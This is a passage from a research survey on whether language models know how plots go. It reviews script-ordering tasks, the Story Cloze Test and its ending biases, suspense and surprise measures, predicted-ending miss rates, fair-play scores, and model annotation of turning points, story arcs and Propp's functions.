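| Choose the steps that belong | Whether "include" or "except" fits between the activity and a step | 1.2 | 38.5 |
| Pick the first step | Which step best follows "start with" | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Put the steps in order | Whether "before" or "after" fits between two steps | 63.8 | 62.9 |

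All the scores are out of 100, but they measure different things. The choosing score combines how many of the right steps BERT found with how many of its choices were right. The first-step score is plain accuracy. The ordering score depends on the longest series of steps that BERT's list and a person's list have in the same order.

Jin and colleagues conclude that BERT captured the order of events well but barely encoded which steps belong to an activity or which come first. The claim about order is doubtful. If you shuffle four steps at random, the longest sequence still in the right relative order covers 60% of them on average. The share falls for longer lists, and they used the longest list they had for each activity, so BERT may well have beaten chance. But their main results include no score for a random order, so we can't tell by how much. It is also odd that a model with a good grasp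 of order rarely found the first step. This may be partly because, as they suggest, the "start with" wording is rare in ordinary text and BERT had few examples to train on.

Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, gave models the harder task of writing out a whole script. They tried sixteen prompts on three models. BART and T5 produced nothing usable. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote lists of steps for baking a cake, but in one list the cake was served at step 3 and put in the oven at step 6. When they gave it the first two steps, one of its lists included adding the flour five times.

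GPT-2 did much better after training on lists that people had written for other activities. Sancheti and Rudinger used 40 activities in all and always tested the model on ones left out of its training. It scored 31 to 32, depending on the prompt, on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written lists. A copy of GPT-2 that started from random settings, with no earlier training, scored only 14 to 19 after training on the same lists. The gap must come from GPT-2's earlier training on other text, which had given it something useful for writing scripts even though simple prompts couldn't bring it out.

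BLEU had no significant correlation with human judgement, however, so the human ratings matter more. Two raters (the researchers themselves, who didn't know which version had written which list) judged three things:

- Relevance: 73% to 85% of the steps belonged to the activity, depending on the prompt.
- Order: 72% to 89% of neighbouring steps were in the right order, counting only pairs in which both steps were relevant.
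- Missing steps: the average was 2.5 to 3.0 on a scale where 1 means almost nothing missing, 3 means notable gaps and 4 means severe ones.

Sancheti and Rudinger then added filters that removed irrelevant or repeated steps and corrected the order. This raised relevance to 83–86% and order to 86–90%. The filters couldn't add steps that GPT-2 had left out, and they also couldn't fix some other mistakes, such as a script for surfing the internet that begins with renting a surfboard.

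BERT and GPT-2 are far smaller than the models people use now, so their mistakes in these tests are weak evidence of what a current model knows.

### The Story Cloze Test

The best-known test of this kind is the Story Cloze Test, in which a program is given the first four sentences of a story and has to pick the right ending from two. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. They paid hundreds of people online to write roughly 50,000 five-sentence stories of everyday life, called ROCStories. To make the test, they showed other workers the first four sentences of a story and asked them to write a right ending and a wrong one. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and make sense on their own.

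In one item, Karen's college assigns her a roommate, who invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that Karen became good friends with her roommate, and the wrong one is that Karen hated her roommate.

Three raters judged each version of each story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only the items on which all three agreed, which left 3,742 of 13,500. They report that people score 100%, but this follows largely from how they selected the items. They also chose not to require a goal and obstacles, and asked only for causally linked events with shared characters. Many of the stories contain some trouble, but the test doesn't require the kind of plot the car-bomb story has.

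At first the test looked hard. Always choosing the first ending scored 51.3%, and the best program Mostafazadeh and colleagues tested scored 58.5%. Chambers and Jurafsky's method did slightly worse than a coin toss. It uses only verbs and grammatical roles, so it can't distinguish going to a homeless shelter from going to the beach. Mostafazadeh's team thought it safe to say that a model that did well would have shown some deeper understanding of stories.

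### Picking the ending without reading the story

That turned out to be wrong within a year. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, without the first four sentences of each story. It used the length of the ending, short word sequences (with most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech) and four-character sequences. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time.

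The same person had written both endings for each story, so the differences came from the task of writing a wrong ending rather than from the writers' skill. The wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates". In Karen's story, a program could choose the ending about friendship over the one about hatred without using any information about the concert.

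Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small language model on ROCStories and used it in two ways. Choosing the ending that was more probable given the story scored only 55%. They then divided that probability by the probability of the ending without the story:

```
score(ending) = p(ending | story) / p(ending)
```

This scored 67.7%. The division matters because some endings are probable whatever came before. If "she was happy" has a probability of 0.020 both with and without the story, the ratio is 1. If "she asked for a refund" has a probability of 0.004 with the story and 0.0005 without it, the ratio is 8, although it is the less probable ending in both cases. The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI between the story and its ending, so it corrects for common sentences much as Chambers and Jurafsky had corrected for common verbs.

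Adding the language model's numbers to the style classifier raised the score from 72.4% to 75.2%, a record at the time. So the story itself added only 2.8 percentage points beyond style.

### The repaired test

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) looked for more of these cues. They found that wrong endings contained more negation, had a less positive tone and mentioned pizza surprisingly often. They suspect that pizza came to mind when writers needed a wrong object in a hurry. They then tried two ways of collecting better endings. In the first, they asked writers to match the two endings in length, subject and tone. In the second, someone changed the last sentence of a complete story until the story no longer made sense, without altering the sentence's length by more than three words or just adding "not". The second method left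 slightly fewer cues.

They compared several programs on the original test and the repaired one.

| Program | Original test | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| Best published system in early 2018 | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Similarity between the words of the story and the ending | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The best system used the story's sequence of events, mood and topic, and appeared to have some understanding of the story. On the repaired test, it did worse than a classifier given only the endings. Evidently, much of its success on the original test came from the endings. The repair was only partial, though, since the classifier still scored 64.4% when it should score 50% on a clean test.

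All these scores predate current language models. A high score from a current model on the same items would be hard to interpret, because the stories have been public for years and the model's web training data may include them along with their answers.

### Telling knowledge from cues and memory

A high score could come from knowledge of how events go, from surface cues in the endings, or from memory of the test items. Each explanation predicts a different result when the test changes.

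| Change to the test | If the model knows how events go | If it uses surface cues | If it remembers the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the first four sentences | Falls to chance | Stays high | May stay high |
| Write new items in the same way and keep them private | Stays high | Stays high | Falls to chance |
| Write new endings that match in length, tone and wording | Stays high | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |
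| Edit the story so that the other ending becomes right | Stays high | Falls below chance | Falls below chance |

The last change is the most informative because it needs no new endings and makes the wrong strategies produce wrong answers. If Karen's roommate drives home during the concert and leaves her stranded, "Karen hated her roommate" becomes the better ending, but a model that relies on negative words or on the published answer will choose the other one. A real model may combine all three strategies, so the size of each drop in accuracy matters more than whether there is a drop.

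It is hard to rule out that a model remembers a test story from its training data. Mostafazadeh and colleagues removed the originals of the test stories from the ROCStories they released, but that helps only with models trained on ROCStories. Large collections also often contain duplicates, so removing a test story from the training data may leave another copy behind. Chambers and Jurafsky found that up to 18% of their news articles were duplicates, mostly agency reports that several papers had reprinted. Weber and colleagues began with 11,040 novels and had 7,101 left after removing duplicates.

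None of these changes separates knowing the order of events from knowing which events go together. A test that does so has to offer the same events in different orders, as Chambers and Jurafsky did. Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried something similar by asking people to put a story's shuffled sentences back in order. People got the order exactly right in 95% of attempts on 50 stories by reliable writers, and in 82% of attempts on 50 random stories. The researchers didn't make this their main test because words like "then" can give the order away. A tester could delete those words but would still need new stories, because a model can also remember the order from a story it has already seen.

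New stories stop working as a check once someone publishes them. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommended that future versions of the Story Cloze Test be completely blind, and they planned to keep revising it.

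## Predictability as a measure of surprise and suspense

The cloze tests score a model on whether its first choice is right. A language model also assigns probabilities to the alternatives, and researchers have used these to measure how surprising and suspenseful a story is. The probabilities may also be evidence of what the model has learned about plots, though this is harder to establish.

### From surprising words to changing beliefs

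Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the text that came next, which is the same number as the penalty in pre-training. Entropy is the average surprisal expected before the next piece of text arrives.

```
surprisal = −log p(what came next)
entropy   = −sum of p × log p, over everything that could come next
```

If two continuations are equally probable, the entropy is 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 0.99, it is only 0.06.

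Word-by-word surprisal is a poor measure of plot because it depends on style as well as events. Suppose a detective novel ends with either "The butler did it" or "The butler perpetrated it". If the model gives "did" a probability of 0.2 and "perpetrated" 0.0005, their surprisals are 1.6 and 7.6, though the reader learns the same thing from both. In *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses*, Zhang and Rosenberg (2025) instead looked at whole events. They had a model write what it predicted would come next in a story, then measured how much the prediction differed in meaning from the actual text.

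Another solution is to measure changes in what a reader believes about the outcome. The economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica proposed this in 2015 for games and mysteries. Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, give their two definitions in roughly this form:

```
surprise = (belief now − belief one step ago)²
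suspense = expected value of (belief one step from now − belief now)²
```

When there are several possible outcomes, we add up the squares for all of them. For example, a murder has three suspects, a butler, a niece and a doctor, and the reader initially considers them equally likely to be guilty. In scene 1, the detective announces that a fingerprint report will arrive in the next scene. The reader knows that the report will implicate one of the three and raise the probability of that person's guilt to 0.8. In scene 2, the report implicates the butler. In scene 3, the niece confesses and proves she did it.

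| After | Butler | Niece | Doctor | Entropy | Surprise | Suspense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1: a report is coming | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Scene 2: it points to the butler | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Scene 3: the niece confesses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.46 | 0 |

After scene 1, any report would raise one suspect's probability by 0.47 and lower the other two by 0.23 each, so the expected change is 0.47² + 0.23² + 0.23², or 0.33. After scene 2, proof of the butler's guilt would bring a change of 0.06, while proof against either of the others would bring a change of 1.46. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected change is 0.34.

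Scene 1 has suspense without surprise, and the reverse is true of scene 3. Entropy differs from both: it drops by about 40% between the first two scenes, while suspense hardly changes. If scene 2 were a dinner with no clues, the suspense after scene 1 would be 0, but the entropy would still be 1.10.

These definitions don't fit everything that readers call suspense. People can feel suspense when they already know the ending, as when they reread a story or when the prologue of *Romeo and Juliet* announces that the lovers will die. A reader who is certain of the outcome expects no change in belief, so the formula gives zero. Ely and colleagues allowed for weights that make some outcomes matter more than others, but the result is still zero when the expected change is zero.

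### Measuring suspense in short stories

Few stories come with a list of suspects, so Wilmot and Keller replaced the reader's beliefs with a numerical summary of the story so far. Their model has three levels. The first is OpenAI's original GPT from 2018, which turns each word into a list of numbers. The second combines the words of a sentence, and the third combines all the sentences up to the current one. They trained the model on about 300,000 short stories from a Reddit forum for writing exercises, both to predict words and to pick the true next sentence out of a batch that included other sentences from the same story.

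To measure suspense at a sentence, they produced 100 candidates for the next sentence and had the model estimate each candidate's probability. They then computed how far each candidate would move the summary and took the average of these distances, weighted by probability. They call the result uncertainty reduction, though it is the expected change in the summary. The matching measure of surprise is how far the actual sentence moved the summary. They also tested the surprisal of the whole sentence and the drop in entropy from one sentence to the next.

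For comparison, five paid readers went through each of 100 test stories one sentence at a time and marked whether the dramatic tension had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Wilmot and Keller added up each reader's marks to get a suspense curve. The table gives the average rank correlation with the readers' curves, where 1 means the same ranking of sentences and 0 means no relation. Where Wilmot and Keller tried two ways of producing candidates, the table gives the better result.

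| Compared with a reader's curve | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another reader's curve | 0.711 |
| Expected change in the summary (suspense) | 0.710 |
| Surprisal of the sentence | 0.523 |
| Actual change in the summary (surprise) | 0.504 |
| Drop in entropy | 0.088 |

The forward-looking measure agreed with readers as well as readers agreed with one another, and clearly better than either measure of surprise did. This is good evidence that suspense is about changes still to come.

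It is weaker evidence that the model follows the plot. Readers marked a rise at 38% of sentences and a fall at 12%, so most of the curves climb through the story and flatten or dip near the end. Any measure that climbed with the sentence number could therefore score well, and Wilmot and Keller's simple baselines (such as word overlap between sentences) don't include such a measure. Position also mattered a lot in their other test, which used the peaks of each measure to locate turning points in film synopses. The best version missed by 7.78 on average, in units scaled to the length of the synopsis. A rule that puts each turning point where screenwriting theory expects it missed by 7.47, and people missed by 4.30.

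Wilmot and Keller write that the model has no higher-level understanding of event structure and most likely picks up textual cues that accompany dramatic changes. They suggest testing this by changing the order of sentences or masking suspenseful words.

### Asking a model for suspense ratings

Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, ran tests of this kind on newer models. They didn't compute suspense from probabilities. They asked models to rate it, using four classic experiments and nearly the same instructions that the human readers had received:

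- Gerrig and Bernardo (1994) used passages from a James Bond novel, with details changed to raise or lower the suspense.
- Brewer and Ohtsuka (1988) asked for ratings at five points in American and Hungarian short stories.
- Delatorre and colleagues (2018) used a story about a boy waiting for a liver transplant. They varied the style, the outcome and whether readers knew the outcome in advance.
- Lehne and Koelsch (2015) split a shortened version of E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" into 65 segments.

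The models were open models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama 2 7B to DeepSeek-V3. Their ratings were often well above or below the human averages, so Matlin and colleagues also made an easier comparison, checking only whether model and human ratings fell in the same half of the scale. Every model agreed with people on all the Bond passages. In the other three experiments, average agreement was 74%, 69% and 81%.

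These figures make the models look better than they are. On average, people rated every version of the Bond passages in the upper half of the scale, so a program that called everything suspenseful would also score 100%. Llama 2 7B scored 68% on the transplant story and 83% on "The Sandman", which is almost exactly what such a program would get, and the average model did about the same.

Models were better at judging whether suspense rose or fell from one segment to the next, and mostly agreed with people. They were much less reliable at the points where people's ratings switched between rising and falling, which are probably the most important points in the plot. They also missed passages that are suspenseful only because of what came earlier. Matlin and colleagues added a reminder to rate each passage "in relation to the storyline so far", but it made no significant difference.

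Matlin and colleagues then damaged the Bond and transplant texts in eleven ways, including swapping words, replacing words with their opposites, shuffling sentences, adding typos and encoding the whole text in a simple cipher. The models' average ratings mostly changed by less than a point. The researchers had expected human ratings to fall in every case, and they concluded that models process suspense differently from people.

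However, no one showed the damaged texts to people, and the expectation is more plausible for some of the eleven changes than for others. Renaming the boy from Robert to Alex shouldn't make his operation less tense for anybody. Shuffling the sentences is more telling, because a rating that stays the same afterwards can hardly depend on the order of events. This fits Wilmot and Keller's suspicion about textual cues, since words like "critical" and "ruptured" remain after shuffling. Still, poor ratings don't prove that a model predicts plots poorly, since it could predict them well and be bad at putting a number on how tense a reader would feel.

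### A hundred predicted endings

A third approach is to ask a model directly how a story will end and see how often it is wrong. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, call their version the 100-Endings metric. It has four steps:

1. Stop the story at the end of a sentence, starting when 10% of the text has gone by.
2. Have a model (Qwen3-32B) describe the ending in two or three sentences. Do this 100 times independently, with the randomness set high.
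3. Have a smaller model (Qwen3-8B) compare each prediction with the actual rest of the story and answer yes or no.
4. Record the share of misses, then move to the next sentence, skipping very short ones.

One example is John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a husband walks an attractive guest home through the snow while his wife stays in with a cold. With 91% of the story told, he is in the guest's flat and about to leave. In some of the 100 predictions of what happens next, he reaches for her, and in others he only touches the curtain. In total, 45 of the predictions are wrong.

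Sui and colleagues applied the metric to stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur fiction, and stories by the ten highest-ranked models on EQ-Bench, a writing benchmark. On EQ-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 grades each story on 22 criteria. For the human stories, its scores in the last column come from smaller samples.

| Stories | Number | Average miss rate | Miss rate after 80% of the text | EQ-Bench score |
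|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Top ten models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The models' stories score higher than *The New Yorker*'s on EQ-Bench, but their miss rate is lower than the amateurs'. The gap is largest late in the story, where nearly four in five predictions about a model's story are right. This agrees with other evidence that model-written stories resolve early. But when Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan its scenes in detail first, the late miss rate for its stories rose from 0.137 to 0.340, so the pattern isn't fixed.

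Length accounts for some of the gap in late miss rates. The *New Yorker* stories average 3,365 words and the models' stories 1,367. Sui and colleagues show that *The New Yorker* still has the highest late miss rate and the models the lowest among stories of similar length, but the size of the gap changes a lot. *New Yorker* stories of 1,070 to 1,789 words have a late miss rate of 0.325, compared with 0.222 for model stories of that length. If we reweight their figures to give the *New Yorker* stories the same mix of word counts as the models' stories, *The New Yorker*'s late miss rate falls from 0.607 to about 0.37. If we match by number of sentences instead, it falls to about 0.50. These estimates are rough because few *New Yorker* stories are so short, but a fair comparison would probably show a much smaller gap than 0.607 to 0.215.

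### Do readers agree with the miss rate?

Sui and colleagues asked five humanities scholars to rate the tension in six stories on a scale of 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the average ratings and the miss rates was 0.657. With only six stories, this correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156), and the 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 1.00.

Individual stories with higher miss rates did not always receive higher ratings. The long story with a miss rate of 0.858 received an average rating of 4.8, by far the highest. But the short story with a rate of 0.865 received 2.6, hardly more than the 2.4 for a story with a rate of 0.449. Models wrote all six stories, so this check doesn't test the comparison with *The New Yorker*.

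Three of the scholars also judged 600 of the predicted endings. When the two people assigned to an ending gave the same verdict, the judging model's verdict matched theirs 68.3% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 70.5% of the time, so the model seems about as good as another reader. It did worst in the last third of the stories, where people agreed more often than they did earlier. This weakness matters because the most striking result is the late miss rate.

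The standard for a match is also unclear. Sui and colleagues describe it as strict, and they told the human judges to accept a prediction only if the specific event occurs. But in the prompt they print for the judging model, they tell it to accept a prediction that gets the "general direction" right, for example by matching the emotional arc. A lenient judge lowers every miss rate, and it may lower them most for stories with a familiar emotional shape.

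### When an unpredictable ending is merely random

Sui and colleagues accept that a story can be unpredictable because it is incoherent. If a meteor killed everyone in the last paragraph of every story, the miss rate would be close to 1. *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models* (Bissell, 2025) compared 120 endings for 30 mystery stories and found that readers' preferences tracked four of six proposed criteria for a good surprise, so readers probably want more than unpredictability.

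The fair play rule in detective fiction is that the ending should be hard to foresee but supported by the clues. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) expresses this rule mathematically by comparing different readers of the same story. A gullible reader follows the obvious clues. A brilliant reader makes the best possible use of all the clues, and a know-it-all reader does the same but also knows everything about how the author tends to write.

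In a simplified version of their argument, we can return to the three suspects and measure each reader by the surprisal of the true culprit, the niece, just before she confesses. Someone with no information gives her a probability of 1/3, a surprisal of 1.10. The gullible reader gives her 0.1, a surprisal of 2.30. If the brilliant reader has noticed her muddy boots and gives her 0.8, the surprisal is 0.22.

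```
how far the gullible reader was misled  = 2.30 − 1.10 = 1.20
how much the clues were worth           = 1.10 − 0.22 = 0.88
gap between the two readers             = 2.30 − 0.22 = 2.08
```

The first two numbers add up to the third. If the two readers interpret the clues equally well, the gap is zero, so the story can't both mislead them and give them useful clues. Wagner and colleagues argue that in practice the two readers are the same person at different times, and they call the difference between them the hindsight gap. For example, the reader understands what the boots mean only after the confession. A story that ends with the meteor has no hindsight gap, because the ending doesn't change how the reader interprets the earlier text.

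To apply this, Wagner and colleagues used language models as simulated readers and asked them to name the most likely culprit after each paragraph. A story's surprise score is the share of paragraphs after which the gullible reader names the wrong culprit. Its fair-play score is how much more often a better reader is right than the gullible one.

| | Christie's Poirot stories | Conan Doyle's Holmes stories |
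|---|---|---|
| Surprise score (simulated gullible reader) | 0.642 | 0.342 |
| Share of paragraphs at which human readers were right | 0.661 | 0.751 |
| Fair-play score (human readers against the gullible one) | 0.325 | 0.067 |

This matches the critics' view that Agatha Christie was better at misdirection than Arthur Conan Doyle, but the numbers come from only ten Poirot and nine Holmes stories, and the fair-play scores from even fewer. Both series are famous, so the simulated reader may have known some of the culprits from its training data. The human readers also guessed right more often with Holmes, which suggests the difference is real.

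In 100 stories written by models, surprise and coherence (how often the know-it-all reader was right) were almost uncorrelated (−0.095). If both were just signs of a good writer, they would rise together. In six of ten stories by Llama 3.3 70B and four of ten by GPT-4o, the know-it-all reader had no real advantage over the gullible one. Newer or larger models were not consistently better.

Readers rated the human-written stories as fairer, more coherent and more enjoyable. Their surprise ratings didn't clearly differ between the two groups, perhaps because incoherent stories surprise people too. The automatic scores are only a rough guide to these impressions, since the surprise score correlated at just 0.15 with the surprise readers reported.

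If most of a model's predictions are right when a fifth of the story is left, the ending was easy to foresee, at least for that model. A high miss rate is harder to interpret, because the writer may have hidden the ending well or picked it at random. To tell which, a researcher would have to check whether the ending makes sense of what came before.

### The model's knowledge or the story's conventions

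A miss rate depends on both the story and the model that makes the predictions. Sui and colleagues used one model and varied the stories, so their results mostly describe the stories. To learn what a model knows, one would keep the stories the same and compare models, or compare a model with people.

For *can language models predict the next twist in a story*, Underwood (2024) read passages of about 900 words from two novels he didn't know, predicted what would happen next, and had a model do the same. Over 51 passages, the accuracy of his predictions correlated with that of the model's at 0.41. Some books were also easier for both. This suggests that part of the difficulty of prediction comes from the book, but one reader and two novels are too few to show how large that part is.

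Qwen3 probably shares many habits with the models that wrote the 320 stories, just as models from four developers often write about lighthouses. A low miss rate might therefore show only that one model can predict what another would write, not that the plots are predictable in general. Sui and colleagues didn't use Qwen3 to write stories, but this doesn't remove habits that all the models share. If Qwen3 had seen some of the *New Yorker* stories in training, however, their endings would be easier for it to predict, so the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

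A predictable ending can also be unconventional. Joy Williams's surrealist story "The Fellow" has a talking dog and a visitor who disappears from a writers' residency during a flood. Its average miss rate is 0.403, well below the average for the models' stories. Sui and colleagues attribute this to its minimal plot, since a vague prediction is easily right when little happens.

A simple control would be to judge the 100 endings predicted for one story against the actual ending of another. If 60% matched the right story and 45% matched the wrong one, most of the success would come from endings general enough to fit almost any story, such as two people sitting quietly together. Only 15 percentage points would come from the story itself. Schwartz and colleagues corrected for generic endings in the Story Cloze Test in much the same way. Without such a control, it is hard to tell whether a match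 rate of nearly 80% late in model-written stories reflects knowledge of plot.

The procedure could also help test the trope account by showing which plot a model predicts. A researcher could stop the shopkeeper's conversation after each of its fifty messages, ask for 100 predictions of how it ends, and count those in which the Assistant takes revenge. A jump in the count at message 30 would show that the model began to predict revenge at that point. The count would still measure only predictions about a character, and the model's own reply to message 31 might be as polite as before.

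## Models as annotators of turning points, story arcs and folktale functions

Miss rates and suspense curves test a model's knowledge of plot indirectly, through its predictions. Other researchers have asked models to label the parts of a plot and compared the labels with trained readers' labels. This is relevant to the second requirement of the trope account, that a model can tell which pattern a text follows. But a model might use a pattern in its predictions without being able to name it, so a low labelling score is hard to interpret.

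### Five turning points and seven arcs

A turning point is an event that changes the direction of a plot. Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata used a screenwriting scheme of five turning points in *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification* (2019). Tian, Huang and colleagues adopted the scheme in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) and explained it to their annotators with a synopsis of *Jaws*. The third column shows how far into a film screenwriters expect each turning point, as a share of the film's length.

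| Turning point | What happens | Expected at | In *Jaws* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The first event after the setting and characters are in place | 10% | Something drags a swimmer underwater |
| Change of plans | The main goal becomes clear | 25% | A boy dies at a crowded beach, so the police chief can no longer accept that there is no shark |
| Point of no return | The main characters commit fully to the goal | 50% | The chief, a scientist and a shark hunter put to sea |
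| Major setback | Everything falls apart, for a while or for good | 75% | The boat's engine fails with the shark close by |
| Climax | The main story reaches its resolution | 94.5% | The chief shoots a scuba tank in the shark's mouth |

A story arc is the rise and fall of the main character's fortune from beginning to end. Tian and colleagues use seven, adapted from a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut:

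- Rags to riches: a gradual rise
- Riches to rags: a gradual fall
- Man in a hole: a fall, then a rise
- Double man in a hole: a fall and a rise, twice
- Icarus: a rise, then a sharp fall
- Cinderella: a rise, a fall, then a large rise
- Oedipus: a fall, a rise, then a large fall

*Jaws* has been labeled "man in a hole", with one fall and one rise. But fishermen catch a tiger shark and the mayor declares the beaches safe before the shark responsible for the deaths attacks again. Counting that lull as a recovery makes the film "double man in a hole". The turning point called "change of plans" is debatable too, since the chief doesn't get the mayor to hire the shark hunter until well after the boy's death. Before we can judge a model's labels, we need to know how often careful people agree with each other.

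### How far people agree

Papalampidi and colleagues collected 99 films with Wikipedia synopses of about 35 sentences each. Two trained annotators marked the same five synopses, choosing one sentence for each turning point. They chose the same sentence 64% of the time, and their choices were on average about a sentence and a half apart. They nearly always agreed on the major setback (1.1% of the synopsis apart) but differed more on the point of no return (10.6%). Each of these two percentages is based on only five synopses.

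Turning points also come at predictable places, so a program can find many of them without using the story's content. On 15 test films, choosing the sentence at the screenwriters' expected position was right 22% of the time, and choosing the position most common in other films was right 28% of the time. The best model that Papalampidi and colleagues trained was right 41% of the time, finding ten more of the 75 turning points than the better position rule. But when the model was wrong, it was often further off than that rule, and its average distance from the right sentence (7.30% of the synopsis) was no better than the rule's (7.28%).

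### Language models on film synopses

Tian and colleagues gave the task to general-purpose language models. They collected 819 synopses of recent films from Wikipedia, leaving out famous films, and had GPT-4 write a matching synopsis for each. Sixteen annotators, who had studied English or had experience of analysing stories, completed several training sessions and a qualifying test. They then labelled 440 of the synopses, with three annotators labelling each one.

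Tian and colleagues report agreement between annotators as a rank correlation of 0.90 (presumably for turning points) and a kappa of 0.62 (presumably for arcs). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa is respectable, but the correlation is less impressive than it looks because turning points come in a fixed order at fairly regular positions. If two people ignored the story and drew each turning point's position at random from the spread that Papalampidi and colleagues measured, their answers would still correlate at about 0.9.

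The table shows how often people and models found the right sentence. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it is within three sentences of the right one, and each figure is an average over the five turning points.

| | Exact sentence | Exact sentence, with the arc as a hint | Within three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.6% | – | 77.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 31.3% | 28.7% | 72.8% |
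| Claude 3 Opus | 30.6% | 30.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 | 25.3% | 27.3% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3% | 22.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.8% | 17.4% | 60.5% |

People identified the exact sentence clearly more often than any model, though they were also wrong more than half the time. Tian and colleagues conclude that most models fall short of people at understanding narrative structure. The scores may overstate the models' ability, because the study doesn't compare them with a position rule. GPT-4's 25.3% is in the range that the two position rules reached on Papalampidi's films. The films and annotators were different, so this is only a rough guide, but the synopses were about the same length.

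The lenient scores are even harder to interpret. If turning points are spread out in these synopses as they were in Papalampidi's, a program that always chose the usual position, without reading the synopsis, would land within three sentences of the correct one roughly 70% of the time. People would then score only slightly higher than the program. A better test would use stories whose turning points come in unusual places, such as a film with its major setback in the first ten minutes.

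Tian and colleagues also tested whether knowing one kind of structure helps models identify the other. Telling the models the story's arc improved GPT-4 and Llama 3's ability to identify turning points by about two percentage points and made Gemini and GPT-3.5 slightly worse, so there was no clear effect. Telling them the turning points helped every model name the arc. Without the turning points, GPT-3.5 named the right arc about 20% of the time, and GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 did so more than 35% of the time. Guessing at random among the seven arcs would score 14%, and always giving the most common arc would score higher. With the turning points, the models came close to the accuracy of people who hadn't been given them.

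The hint includes a good deal of human judgement, so this result may not show that the models can work out an arc from its parts. The hard part of naming an arc is deciding which events are big enough to count as a fall or a rise, and the annotators had already picked out the five most important events. Tian and colleagues could check how much this matters by giving the models five sentences chosen by position instead.

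All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so the scores are best read as results for models of that time. The problems with the scoring would also affect tests of newer models.

### Marking Propp's functions

Like loosely defined turning points, Propp's functions proved hard to mark in *ProppLearner* (Finlayson, 2015), even though Propp described all 31 in detail. Finlayson had annotators mark up fifteen of the Russian tales that Propp analysed, about 19,000 words in English translation.

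One of these tales is "Nikita the Tanner". The tsar begs Nikita to rescue the princess from a dragon, but Nikita refuses. The tsar then sends five thousand children to plead with him, and Nikita weeps when he sees their tears. He winds himself in hemp and pitch so that the dragon can't eat him, and goes out to fight. Propp lists two functions here, one in which somebody asks the hero for help and one in which the hero agrees. The request could be the tsar's plea, the children's plea or the whole passage. The text never states the agreement, which must come after Nikita weeps and before he winds himself in hemp.

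Finlayson's annotators dealt with the first problem by marking a stretch of text and a key word for each function. When a function was only implied, they marked the most closely related event and noted whether it came before or after the implied one. When two trained annotators later marked the same fifteen tales under a fuller scheme, they agreed very well on the functions, with a kappa above 0.9.

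This doesn't show that people would find the same functions on their own. Finlayson's annotators used an appendix in Propp's book that lists which functions occur in which tale, so they had to decide where the hero agrees to help, for example, but not whether he does. Bod, Löwe and Saraf, in *How Much Do Formal Narrative Annotations Differ?*, proposed the harder test of training people in Propp's system and letting them analyse the tales themselves. They suspected that a story often has several consistent analyses, with no single right one. If so, it would be fairer to score a model by whether trained people also give its answer than by whether it matches one official answer.

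Finlayson wanted the corpus for a program that would rediscover Propp's functions from the tales. The program worked from tales in which people had marked the events, who did what to whom, and how good or bad each event was for the hero on a scale from −3 to +3. People had to supply these ratings because software of the time couldn't reliably infer, for example, that a murder is bad for the victim. The program then grouped similar events, and its groups matched Propp's with a score of 0.51 to 0.71, depending on the method of calculation (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). It did best on villainy, the hero's fight with and victory over the villain, and the reward. So a program can recover at least some of Propp's functions from annotations of fairly simple facts about events.

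### Motifs in *Cinderella*

Folklorists also classify tales by motifs, such as a cruel stepmother or a glass shoe, which are smaller and more concrete than functions. Arčon, Robnik-Šikonja and Tratnik (2025), in *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs*, gave GPT-4.5 Preview whole versions of *Cinderella* and asked it whether each of fifteen motifs was present. On thirteen versions that people had also labelled, 98% of its answers were correct, or about four mistakes in 195 answers.

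Many of the correct answers were "no". In the wider collection, most of the fifteen motifs appear in fewer than a third of the tales, so a program that always answered "no" would probably be right more than half the time. But 98% is far above that, and some of the model's comments suggest that it was using the details of each text. For example, when asked whether one tale contained helpful birds, it answered "no" and added that the helper was a cow.

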